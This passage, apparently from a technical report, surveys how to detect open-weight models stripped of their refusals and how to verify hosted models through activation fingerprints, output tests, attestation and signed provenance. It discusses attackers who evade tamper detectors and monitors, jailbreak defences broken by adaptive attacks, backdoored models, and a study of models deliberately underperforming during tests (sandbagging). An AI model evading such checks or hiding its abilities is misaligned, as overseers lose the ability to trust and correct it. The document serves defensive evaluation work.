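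The third rule addresses the same base-rate problem. One classifier, which Pendlebury and colleagues trained mostly on malware, scored 0.96 when malware made up 90% of the test apps and 0.30 when it made up 10%. Its developers reported scores of up to 0.99 on a set that was 86% malware. Under all three rules, the classifier with the highest published score came last of three over the two test years.

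Regular retraining helps, but an extended version of the study, also called *TESSERACT* (2024), concludes that classifiers may still not stay consistent over time. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested ten Android classifiers that received between 50 and 400 newly labelled apps every month, along with four versions of Transcendent. Over the 30 months ending in December 2024, the monthly F1 score of every method trended downwards, regardless of the number of new labels.

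The decline was severe on their main data set, mild on a second and absent on two others. Drift is therefore not inevitable, and how long a detector stays accurate depends on the population it monitors. No comparable measurement exists for detectors of stripped models. These detectors may lose accuracy faster, because new model families appear several times a year, or more slowly, because the refusal signal seems to work similarly across families.

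### Which remedies carry over

Some drift disappears if the inspector keeps the test conditions constant. Hurtado uses the same 500 prompt pairs for every model and records cryptographic hashes of the source files, so anyone repeating the audit can check that the prompts haven't changed. An operator monitoring a running model should also keep the template, numerical precision and software version constant, because different servers can produce slightly different numbers from the same weights. A change in the readings is then much more likely to come from the model.

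Keeping a separate baseline for each model family is easy, but setting separate thresholds is harder because each threshold has fewer harmless examples behind it. Hurtado's 37 harmless models cover four families, or about nine per family. If a family's threshold raised no false alarms on nine models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28%. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% would require about 3,000 harmless models in each family, and a newly released family has none.

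For new model families, the detector may do better to abstain, returning no verdict when a model is too unlike the ones used for calibration. Transcendent does this for malware. It compares each new app with known examples of the class the classifier assigned it, and rejects the classification if the app is too unusual for that class. A tamper detector could similarly withhold a clean verdict from a model that looks more unusual than nearly all the known harmless ones.

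This needs a large calibration set too. In the usual form of the calculation, the strangeness of a model is

(1 + number of calibration models at least as strange) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. With 37 harmless models, the lowest possible value is 1/38, or about 2.6%. A cut-off of 0.1% would require at least 999.

Abstention doesn't always improve the remaining verdicts. Herzog and colleagues let each classifier set aside its least certain cases every month. This raised the F1 score on the remaining apps for all four versions of Transcendent but lowered it for most of the other classifiers. In at least one of those, many errors involved apps that looked typical, so the classifier kept those errors and set aside cases it would have classified correctly. Missing DarkIdol, the uncensored Llama whose activations look intact, would be the same kind of error, and no rule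 that abstains on unusual activations would prevent it.

With almost no extra work, a hub could test its detector in time order. It would set the threshold on models uploaded before November 2025, when Heretic models first appeared in large numbers, and test it on models uploaded afterwards. This would give a first estimate of how well the detector handles a new tool for removing refusals.

Model inspectors can also get labels faster than malware researchers can. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped their data set at the end of 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. The short test of whether a model refuses a set of harmful requests takes minutes. If a hub tested 400 random uploads a month, it would use at most 20 machine hours and could measure the current false-alarm rate to within about three percentage points. It could then adjust the threshold using models whose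 behaviour it had checked. This is safer than treating every recent upload as normal, because an attacker can gradually train an anomaly detector to accept his activity, as Axelsson warns.

A random sample is much less useful for measuring the detection rate, because at a base rate of 1%, 400 uploads would contain only about four stripped models. The hub would have to collect recent stripped models separately, and the openly labelled ones are the easiest to find. Their makers have no reason to hide the edit, so a detection rate measured on them may overstate the rate for mislabelled models, which the hub most needs to catch.

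## Attackers who know the detector

Most published detection rates for stripped models were measured on models whose makers weren't hiding anything. Suppose a hub holds 100 stripped models, of which 90 are honestly labelled and 10 are disguised as ordinary fine-tunes by makers who have worked to avoid detection. If a detector catches 81 of the honestly labelled models and one of the disguised ones, its overall detection rate is 82%. But the hub could have found the 90 by reading their labels, so it needed the detector only for the disguised models, where the detection rate is 10%.

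A larger sample of the same kind doesn't fix this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker would search for one deliberately.

### Mimicry in intrusion detection

Security researchers met this problem in host-based intrusion detection, which monitors the programs on one computer. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded programs' system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. They slid a short window along the record of a program's normal calls and stored in a database which calls followed which. Any later combination that wasn't in the database counted as a mismatch. In their worked example, changing one call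 in a sequence of eight produced 4 mismatches in 18 comparisons.

Sending 112 varied test messages through the mail program sendmail produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, so normal behaviour was compact enough to learn. Four known attacks, three on sendmail and one on a printing program, produced mismatches in 0.3% to 4.2% of comparisons. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss some intrusions, such as those using a stolen account. The attacks they caught were existing ones, written without knowledge of this detector.

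Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested pH, a descendant of the same detector. It caught an off-the-shelf attack on a file server. They then searched for what they called a mimicry attack, a variant that would do similar damage while producing only sequences that pH had learned as normal. Once their search software was ready, they found one in a few hours.

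Wagner and Soto acknowledge that their evidence was limited. They checked the sequence against a stricter relative of pH and got no mismatches, but they didn't build or run a working attack, and they examined only one attack on one program. Their results showed that a risk existed but not how large it was.

The detector was vulnerable because it measured a pattern that usually came with damage, and an attacker could change the pattern while keeping the damage. The activation gap and rank-one energy have the same weakness, since they usually accompany lost refusals but don't measure them directly. DarkIdol, the uncensored Llama, shows that a model can lose its refusals while its activations still look intact, although nobody knows whether its maker intended this.

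Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, argue that mimicry received too much attention and that detectors built to resist it raised more false alarms or missed other kinds of attack. By their count, only one of the successful attacks in the 1996 study could reasonably have used mimicry. They add that attackers can also get around virus scanners and firewalls, yet organisations still find both worth running. Somayaji had helped to build both the 1996 detector and pH, so he was defending his own work. But the argument about false alarms also applies to model hubs, where a detector hardened against a few skilled attackers could easily become worse at finding everyone else.

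### What the attacker knows

How much a measured detection rate is worth depends on what the attacker knows about the detector.

| Attacker's knowledge | Position with a published scanner | Value of the measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | Makes the model without regard to it | A fair estimate, if the test included similar removal methods |
| Aware of the method, but not the prompts or threshold | Can estimate roughly how the model will score | Probably too high, by an unknown amount |
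| In possession of the exact detector and probe set | Can see the verdict before publishing | Almost none |

If a scanner is open source and run with its default prompts, every attacker who looks for it falls in the last row. These attackers can scan their own weights in private, whereas someone breaking into a network risks setting off an alarm with each attempt. If they publish only models that pass, the scanner will detect none of those models, however well it did in its original test.

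Tests in other areas often give the attacker less access than the owner of a checkpoint has. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights, and can query the defended system for up to ten rounds. The owner of a checkpoint can query the model any number of times.

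Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about a defence except perhaps a small secret, which is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. They call success against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence "an absolute bare-minimum". By that standard, the published results on public stripped models are a first step.

Hurtado reports that an owner with full access trained one small model to pass the two-signal audit while it stayed unsafe and coherent. The result covers only one model family at one size, so it is unknown how easily the attack would carry over to larger models. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't evade the audit in his tests, which suggests that few people would evade it by accident. He also cites research in which activation monitors on their own could be evaded.

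Evading the detector is even easier if the hub lets uploaders say which original model to compare against. In Hurtado's tests, a dishonest choice of this reference model defeated both signals. A hub can prevent this by choosing the reference itself and getting it from the original publisher.

### Would secret probes help?

Defenders could publish the method but keep the prompts secret and change them regularly. In 1996, Forrest and colleagues made a similar suggestion, that each site learn its own database of normal behaviour. An attack that worked at one site might then fail at another, and somebody would be more likely to notice it. Wagner and Soto doubted that this would help much, because computers running the same software behave so similarly that an attacker could approximate one site's database from several others. They didn't test how close the approximation would be.

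According to Carlini and colleagues, a secret is useful only if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. A hub could meet the first condition by drawing new prompts from a large private pool. The second is harder to meet because the uploader learns something about the test from every score the hub returns. The hub would reveal less by returning only a verdict instead of a score for each concept, and limiting repeat submissions would also help.

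Even keeping the probe prompts secret may not change the result, because different prompts can measure much the same thing. The refusal direction barely changed when Xu and Sheng used far fewer prompts. Hurtado's evading model also passed when he measured it on prompts that its owner hadn't trained on, so changing the probe set probably wouldn't have caught it.

Evidence from a neighbouring field is also discouraging. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Secrecy gave only limited protection to one defence that relied on a hidden second prompt. Attacks against it succeeded 76% of the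 time without knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

Secret prompts are more useful in behavioural tests, where they may expose a model that refuses only well-known test requests.

### Combining signals and testing behaviour

Two detectors that each miss 10% of stripped models will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but the misses aren't independent when an attacker targets both. Hurtado's audit combines two quite different signals, and the evading model got past both. Nasr and colleagues also found that stacking several detectors didn't stop their attacks.

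Inoue and Somayaji still favour several simple detectors that measure different things, mainly because each can have a low false-alarm rate while together they cover more kinds of attack. That is a good reason for a hub to combine signals when screening the ordinary range of uploads, but it doesn't show that the combination would stop an attacker who knows all the detectors.

A behavioural test is the most promising addition because it measures the behaviour the attacker wants to keep. A stripped model is useful to its maker only if it answers harmful requests at some point. The model that evaded Hurtado's audit gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful requests he held back for testing, so a behavioural test would have caught it in minutes.

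A model that behaves well until it receives a trigger is hard to detect. The closest evidence comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that hide their abilities during tests. A red team prepared five models, two that underperformed on purpose and three harmless ones with odd habits meant to cause false alarms. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which were which. They classified one model correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

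Behavioural tests did worst in that game. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, did better but also reacted to the decoys. Hiding an ability is different from hiding a willingness to answer harmful requests, and five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that behavioural or internal tests will catch what the other misses when somebody has prepared for both.

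A larger programme reached similar conclusions. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review a multi-year effort by the US intelligence community's research agency to find hidden backdoors in models. Analysing weights was fast and worked best on small models with reference sets available, but was much less effective on large, complex models. They conclude that no single safeguard is enough, and recommend combining checks on a model's origin with filtering and monitoring while the model runs.

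### Making evasion expensive

A defender who can't make evasion impossible might still make it take more time and computing power. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven defences for image classifiers, argues that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues take the same view of a defence that a GPU cluster could overcome in a day.

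*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) instead assumes an attacker with a limited computing budget, because someone willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost could train a model without safeguards from scratch. Defenders therefore only need to withstand attacks within that budget, but they are far from doing so. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often claimed that their tamper-resistant models could withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When outsiders tested such models, the best withstood only several hundred.

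Evading the detector might also make the model less capable. Hurtado's evading model scored 58% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the original, and 51% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 57%. He considers these losses comparable to those from ordinary public abliterations. They would therefore hardly deter someone who already accepts the losses from abliteration.

Unlike most attacks, tampering with a model requires the work of evading a scanner only once, because thousands of people can then download or repackage the same checkpoint. Making evasion take ten times as much effort would still stop casual uploaders, who are probably the majority, but it would matter much less to someone who wanted to place one altered model in a widely used supply chain.

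### Who has a reason to hide?

Most makers of uncensored models advertise them, and they would gain nothing by hiding the edit from a scanner as long as hubs host such models. A detection rate measured on their models is therefore a reasonable guide to how well the detector will work on similar ones, including those that someone else, unaware of the scanner, later repackages under a misleading name.

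Evasion matters mainly when a model is mislabelled or is swapped for another in a supply chain, because the attacker then needs the victim to believe that the model is ordinary.

If hubs started removing every model that a scanner flagged, makers who now label their work openly would have a reason to disguise it. Wagner and Soto warned that a detector may stop working once it becomes popular, because attackers adapt to it. The ready-made attack they studied already included a step against one common protection by default, even when the target didn't use that protection. Model editing is also concentrated in a few tools such as Heretic, so a change to one of them could make an earlier detection rate obsolete within weeks.

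### What a fair test should report

A fair test starts with a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues define as the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a tamper detector, the attacker's goal would be a model that answers harmful requests, remains useful and passes the scan. The developer should report a separate detection rate for each level of attacker knowledge, all at the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise a stricter threshold could make the detector look more robust while it flags many more harmless models.

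The evaluator also has to check that each test model is still unsafe under the conditions the detector uses. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) found that hidden behaviour was not always active under a detector's prompt, even when it had been confirmed while the attack was being built. If the behaviour is inactive, a detector that passes the model hasn't missed anything, and one that flags it may have detected only that the weights were edited. For stripped models, this means measuring compliance using the same chat template and numerical precision as the scan.

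Results should also report the attackers' effort and how capable the models remain, as in the tamper-resistance tests by Hossain and colleagues. Almost any detector can look strong when it is tested against only one attack with default settings.

Some of the attacks should come from people who did not develop the detector. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Evaluators should hide the final test models from the detector's developers, as the TrojAI programme did, and include decoys like those in the auditing game. They can publish the outcomes without releasing the models that evade detection, which Hurtado withheld.

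Even a good result has to be worded carefully because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, an experiment can't prove that a defence is robust, only that the attacks tried didn't break it. A developer could reasonably report, for example, that five outside teams with full knowledge of the detector spent 200 hours each and produced no useful model that passed it. No published tamper detector for open-weight models appears to have a result like that.

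## Checking a model that someone else is running

Even if a checkpoint scans clean, someone can later swap the weights on the server or change the model's behaviour while it runs. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 evaluation, found that manipulating prompts or internal representations substantially increased harmful responses from open-weight models, even those hardened against harmful fine-tuning.

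Services sometimes change without their customers knowing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. A system prompt isn't part of the weights, so a file scan would have missed all three.

Telemetry from the running model could detect both kinds of change. For example, deleting the refusal direction at run time should shrink the gap between activations on harmful and harmless requests, much as abliteration does. The operator would see this only in activations recorded after the point in the model where the deletion happens.

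### Why believe the host's report?

The operator collects this telemetry, and a dishonest operator can fake it by taking all the measurements from a genuine copy of the model while sending customers' requests to a stripped one. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of hosted models and found that customers cannot, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest operator. A customer therefore needs an operator that is willing to be checked, or has to rely on the model's replies as evidence.

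The available methods test whether the promised model is running. This is easier than judging an unknown derivative, because the verifier knows the correct readings and can treat any large deviation as a failure. But the result is weaker evidence about safety. For example, Abliteration AI, which sells access to an abliterated GLM-5.3, could publish that model's fingerprint, and a match would prove only that customers are getting the abliterated model. A mismatch with the official model wouldn't prove that anyone removed its refusals either, since quantization or a new system prompt can also cause one.

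### Fingerprints of activations

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the host send a compact record of its activations with each reply. The method has four steps:

1. While the model writes, the host looks at the last layer's activations. Once every 32 tokens, it keeps the 128 largest values and their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and sends the coefficients.
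3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the reference model. This is faster than generating the reply, because the software can process all the tokens at once.
4. The verifier compares its own 128 largest values with those the polynomial gives at the same positions.

The polynomial saves space because a coefficient takes 2 bytes, while a position and a value together take 6. The 128 coefficients and one extra number needed for decoding take 258 bytes per 32 tokens.

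The comparison can't require an exact match, because computers correctly running the same model can get slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, since each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order depends on the chip, the software and even how many other requests the server is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different replies when given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off.

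TOPLOC keeps the largest activations because rounding affects small ones most. Computers store each activation as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. TOPLOC allows some error in both, but a reply fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

Across two types of graphics card and three implementations of attention, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Substituting a different model produced at least 125, and adding a hidden system prompt produced at least 67, even when the prompt only told the model to praise tacos. TOPLOC therefore made no errors in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing the same error statistics, and none of the substitutes was a derivative of the promised model. Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder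 to detect, and they found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation. Nobody appears to have tested whether TOPLOC would detect an abliterated copy, particularly on harmless requests.

Karvonen and colleagues propose a more compact fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The host and the verifier each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few. The method then measures the distance between the two results. It detected 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999 from two tokens.

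Differences between chips made subtler changes much harder to detect. In one test, the host stored the model's cache of earlier computations at 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit. For a mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model, detecting this with an AUROC of 0.999 took 0.28 bytes of fingerprint per token when both sides used the same type of chip. It took 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much, when the host used an older type. Part of the reason may be that the experts a token uses in such models can depend on the other requests in the batch. This dependence would also add noise to the routing logs of a live service.

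### A host that runs both models

Activation fingerprints prove only that the activations match the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a host could produce any text, run it through the genuine model, and send a perfect fingerprint.

They answer that cheating this way saves no money, since a host that substitutes a cheaper model still has to run the expensive one to get the right activations. This is a reasonable defence against cost-cutting but a weak one against safety tampering, because a host that removes refusals may not be trying to save money. Processing finished text is also three to five times as fast as generating it, so running the tampered model's replies through the original might add only a fifth to a third to the computing time.

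A host can also cheat by waiting to see which requests the verifier asks about. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a way to prevent this by making the host commit to its activations first. The host uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes activations in terms of a few active features. It lists the 32 strongest features for each token, combines the lists into one cryptographic hash, and sends the hash with the reply. After receiving the hash, the verifier chooses random tokens and asks for their lists, which the host can no longer alter without changing the hash. The verifier then checks the lists against published reference values, without running the model.

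In tests on three models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the method rejected all 17 substitutes, including some trained to imitate the expected features. It raised no false alarms in 112 honest runs of the smallest model, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.6%. None of the substitutes was a copy of the promised model with its safeguards removed. Liu also acknowledges that a host can still run the genuine model alongside the substitute and commit to the genuine features. The defence is again that this costs about as much as serving the genuine model honestly.

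Token-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks which tokens were picked. To pick a token, the software typically adds random noise to each candidate's score and takes the highest total. If the host and the verifier use the same random seed, they get the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. In tests of honest hosts, more than 98% of tokens matched.

Suppose the reference model, given a harmful request, scores "Sorry" at 7 and "Sure" at 4, and the seed adds 0.3 to the first and 0.5 to the second. The totals are 7.3 and 4.5, so the verifier expects "Sorry". If the host returned "Sure", the gap is 2.8. Running the genuine model on the finished text doesn't help the host, because the verifier computes the gap from the text that was returned.

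Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, and the 8-bit cache within roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test a model stripped of its refusals, which may be harder to detect. Once a reply has begun to comply, even a model that normally refuses may well continue it, so the large gaps could be confined to the first few words. A single gap of 2.8 in a 200-token reply adds only 0.014 to the average. A verifier looking for lost refusals should therefore include harmful requests and examine the largest gaps as well as the average. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, scores that emphasised rare, large gaps were better at finding occasional sampling errors.

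Numerical noise also affects this method. For the mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model, an honest server running Hugging Face's software deviated about as much as one using the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main results and argue that users must decide how much deviation to accept. Customers also need the host to share its random sampling seeds. They can avoid this by turning sampling off, but a dishonest host could serve the genuine model only for those requests.

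Cryptographic proofs would settle which model produced a reply, because the host would have to prove that the reply came from particular weights. *NanoZK* (2026) proves the computation layer by layer and lets an auditor check the proof without seeing the weights. But such proofs can be slow to generate and check. Ong and colleagues estimate that an earlier system, zkLLM, would take about 23 days to generate the proof for a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 18 days to check it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) aims for a scheme that needs less computation and doesn't require the verifier to rerun the model.

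### Tests on outputs alone

If the host won't cooperate, a customer can compare its replies with those of the genuine model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The customer collects several replies to each prompt from both sources and counts how many positions have the same token in each pair of replies. The test statistic is

D = (average matches within the reference's replies) + (average matches within the service's replies) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

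If the models are identical, all three averages should be about the same, say 20, and D should be about 0. If replies from different sources match in only 14 positions on average, D is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. To check whether a D of 12 could be due to chance, the customer shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models, using about ten replies to each of 25 prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate. It also detected a lightly fine-tuned Llama more than half the time, even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Some were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. These results don't show that any of the 11 had lost its refusals.

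A host can defeat the test by mixing replies from the two models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a quantized model supplied 20% of the replies, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than chance. A host could also send only harmful requests to a stripped model, and a test using Wikipedia passages would then find nothing. Checking whether replies exactly match those from a reference copy doesn't work either. When Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several services, no reply exactly matched the one from their own copy.

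The reference can be an official service, so this approach also works for models whose weights are secret. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it to check resellers of closed models and warns that passing does not prove that a service is faithful. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) propose output fingerprints that need fewer resources to identify the model behind a service.

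Other tests compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, so they need no reference model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x" every hour and record the probabilities the service reports for the first token of the reply. Averaging several readings removes much of the numerical noise. The test had an AUROC of 0.915 on deliberately small changes and could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, though LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes across 189 services, 34 of them in open-weight models. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, none confirmed the details. The test can't distinguish a change in weights from a change in software. It also works only on services that report these probabilities, which were 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter.

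*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a test that uses only the model's replies. It relies on prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. The test had an AUROC of 0.9. Over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes among 53 services. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. Because the test detects only changes, it would miss a service whose model was stripped from the first day.

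Sending harmful requests needs no reference model either, but a host that recognises the test prompts can send them to the genuine model.

### Attesting the loaded weights

Hardware attestation identifies the weights themselves. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the host's other software can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to graphics processors. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains how to include the weights:

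1. The hardware measures the server software when it starts and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
2. The server software computes a hash of the weights it loads and adds it to the signed evidence.
3. The customer checks the signature, confirms that the software is a version whose source code is public, and compares the hash with the developer's.

The hash covers the stored weights, not the activations, so numerical noise doesn't affect the check, which also has no statistical error rate. But a quantized copy will fail unless someone the customer trusts has published its hash. The hash also doesn't cover system prompts or code that alters activations, so the customer has to be sure that the measured software and its settings rule out such changes.

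Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in the chip maker, as Cai and colleagues note. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that the trusted execution environments behind attestation are designed to resist software attacks. The host usually has physical possession of the machine, so a determined host might be able to attack the hardware instead.

Attestation can also connect a model's identity to its behaviour. In *Attestable Audit*, an auditor tests the weights inside a protected machine and issues a certificate tied to their hash. The paper's example tests resistance to prompt injection, but a refusal test could presumably work the same way. Customers would then know how the running weights had performed on the test, even if the weights were secret.

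The checks need very different things from the customer and the host:

| Check | What the verifier must hold | Help needed from the host | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues) | Reference weights, prompt and reply | Sends fingerprints | For a 13-billion-parameter model, 0.26 milliseconds per token for the host and 81 milliseconds per check |
| Token-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | Reference weights, prompt, reply and seed | Shares its seeds and sampling method | One pass through the model per reply |
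| Committed features (Liu) | Published reference values | Commits to features and reveals some | At most 2.1% more time with 32 requests at once, 18.5% with one |
| Comparing replies (Gao and colleagues) | Replies from the genuine model | None | Under $1 per test |
| Tracking first-token probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | Earlier readings from the service | Reports probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
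| Hardware attestation (Cai and colleagues) | Expected hashes of the weights and software | Runs suitable hardware and signs evidence | About 3% of throughput with 64 requests at once, 15% with one |

### A host's own logs

An honest host has good reasons to check itself, because insiders, intruders and bugs can change what its customers receive. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded replies for weeks before anyone detected it.

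The host already has the weights, seeds and activations, so it can use the most sensitive tests. As with routing logs, it could replay a sample of requests through an approved copy or run a fixed probe set, and compare fingerprints or activation gaps. A replay has to use the approved system prompt, because a tampered prompt would otherwise affect both runs equally. Neither check is much use against an insider who can edit the logs, so different people should control the model and the records.

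Storage needn't be a problem. Ong and colleagues calculate that the last-layer activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama would take 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 conversations of 4,096 tokens. TOPLOC fingerprints for the same conversations would take about 3.3 gigabytes.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because activations can reveal the text that produced them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that two different inputs never produce the same sequence of last-layer activations, so in principle the activations contain everything in the text. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reconstructed prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from internal states, in tests that included medical conversations. The attack could still recover text with a similar meaning when enough noise was added to the activations to make the model's output significantly worse.

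A host should protect full activation logs as carefully as transcripts and delete them on the same schedule. Compact fingerprints contain far less information, but an outside verifier using TOPLOC or Token-DiFR also needs the prompt and the reply, so a third party can read the conversation unless the customer does the checking.

The host can avoid recording customers' data by logging activations only on its own test prompts. But those logs would miss a change that affects only some customers, or one that switches off whenever the model detects a test.

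## What provenance records and hosting platforms can do

The best detectors of stripped models compare a suspect model with a trusted original. A hub that uses them must know which original to compare each upload with and whether its copy of that original is genuine. It also needs a rule for handling the models it flags.

### Who chooses the reference

Detectors that use no reference have done poorly on public models. The stronger methods all measure how a model has changed, so using them requires knowing which model it was modified from.

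That starting point can't come from the uploader. If someone has already altered the model that the uploader names as the parent, the two-signal audit can't show what the upload has lost. Hurtado therefore wants the reference to rest on a hash signed by the publisher or a hardware-backed record of the model's lineage. An honest mistake in naming the parent matters less, because a close relative of the true parent can also serve as the reference.

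In an example from Google, a company checks each model in its software pipeline against a Llama model that it names in the command. This is reasonable for a company inspecting its own downloads, because it has no motive to name the wrong model. If a hub ran the same command using the parent model listed in the uploader's description, it would be relying on the uploader to name the right one.

### Hashes and signatures

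A user can check a downloaded file against a published hash, but an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash. Digital signatures solve this problem because only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a model-signing project that applies this to checkpoints, which usually consist of many files:

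1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the checkpoint.
2. It lists the hashes and file names in a manifest and signs the manifest.
3. The user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

If an attacker changes a single weight, the hash of the file containing it no longer matches the hash in the signed manifest. If the attacker edits the manifest too, its signature is no longer valid. The manifest can also cover small files such as the chat template, which can change a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same.

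A signature identifies who signed a checkpoint but doesn't show that the model is safe, since the maker of a stripped model can also sign it. Hugging Face already lets users sign their commits (saved changes to a repository). This ties an upload to the holder of a key but doesn't establish which model the upload was derived from.

The publisher's signature also doesn't cover a quantized copy that somebody else made. Publishers could sign their own quantized copies in the most popular formats. For the rest, a hub could ask uploaders which tool and settings they used, repeat the conversion on the signed original, and compare the result with the upload. Simple rounding gives the same output every time, so the two files should match exactly. For many of the most common derivatives, this would replace a statistical judgement with a yes-or-no test. Some quantization methods also depend on sample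 data, which the uploader would have to share.

### Declared parents

On Hugging Face, an uploader can use a metadata field to name a new model's parent and state whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. The uploader supplies this information, so the hub needs to check it.

The field can also be empty or useless. 10a Labs could not trace 6.3% of stripped repositories, mostly models that openly advertised their lack of refusals. That figure does not measure how often a stated parent is false, and someone passing off a stripped model as ordinary has the most reason to state a false one.

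### Working out lineage from the weights

A hub can check a model's claimed parent by measuring how far apart the two models' weights are. Suppose a developer turns base model A into chat model B, which moves the weights by a distance of 3. Somebody then abliterates B to make C, which moves the weights another 0.5 in a perpendicular direction. C is 0.5 from B but √(3² + 0.5²), or about 3.04, from A. Linking each model to its nearest neighbour recovers the chain from A to B to C.

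The distance between the official model B and the altered copy C is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which came first. Upload dates help, but someone can post an altered copy before the hub has the official one. The publisher's signature identifies B as the official model because C's maker can't produce that signature.

Before measuring distances, the hub may want to know whether two models are related at all. A statistical test can use the order of their internal units. If two developers train models from separate random starts, the first unit in one model has no special connection with the first unit in the other. The inspector measures the similarity between the models in their actual order, then shuffles one model's units many times and measures it again. The chance of a result this strong between unrelated models is

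p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar) / (number of shuffles + 1)

A derivative normally keeps its parent's units in the same order. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the original similarity, p is 0.001. At this cut-off, a hub comparing one upload with 2,000 unrelated candidates would get two false matches on average. More shuffles allow a stricter cut-off. More seriously, a derivative's maker can defeat this simple version of the test by reordering the units.

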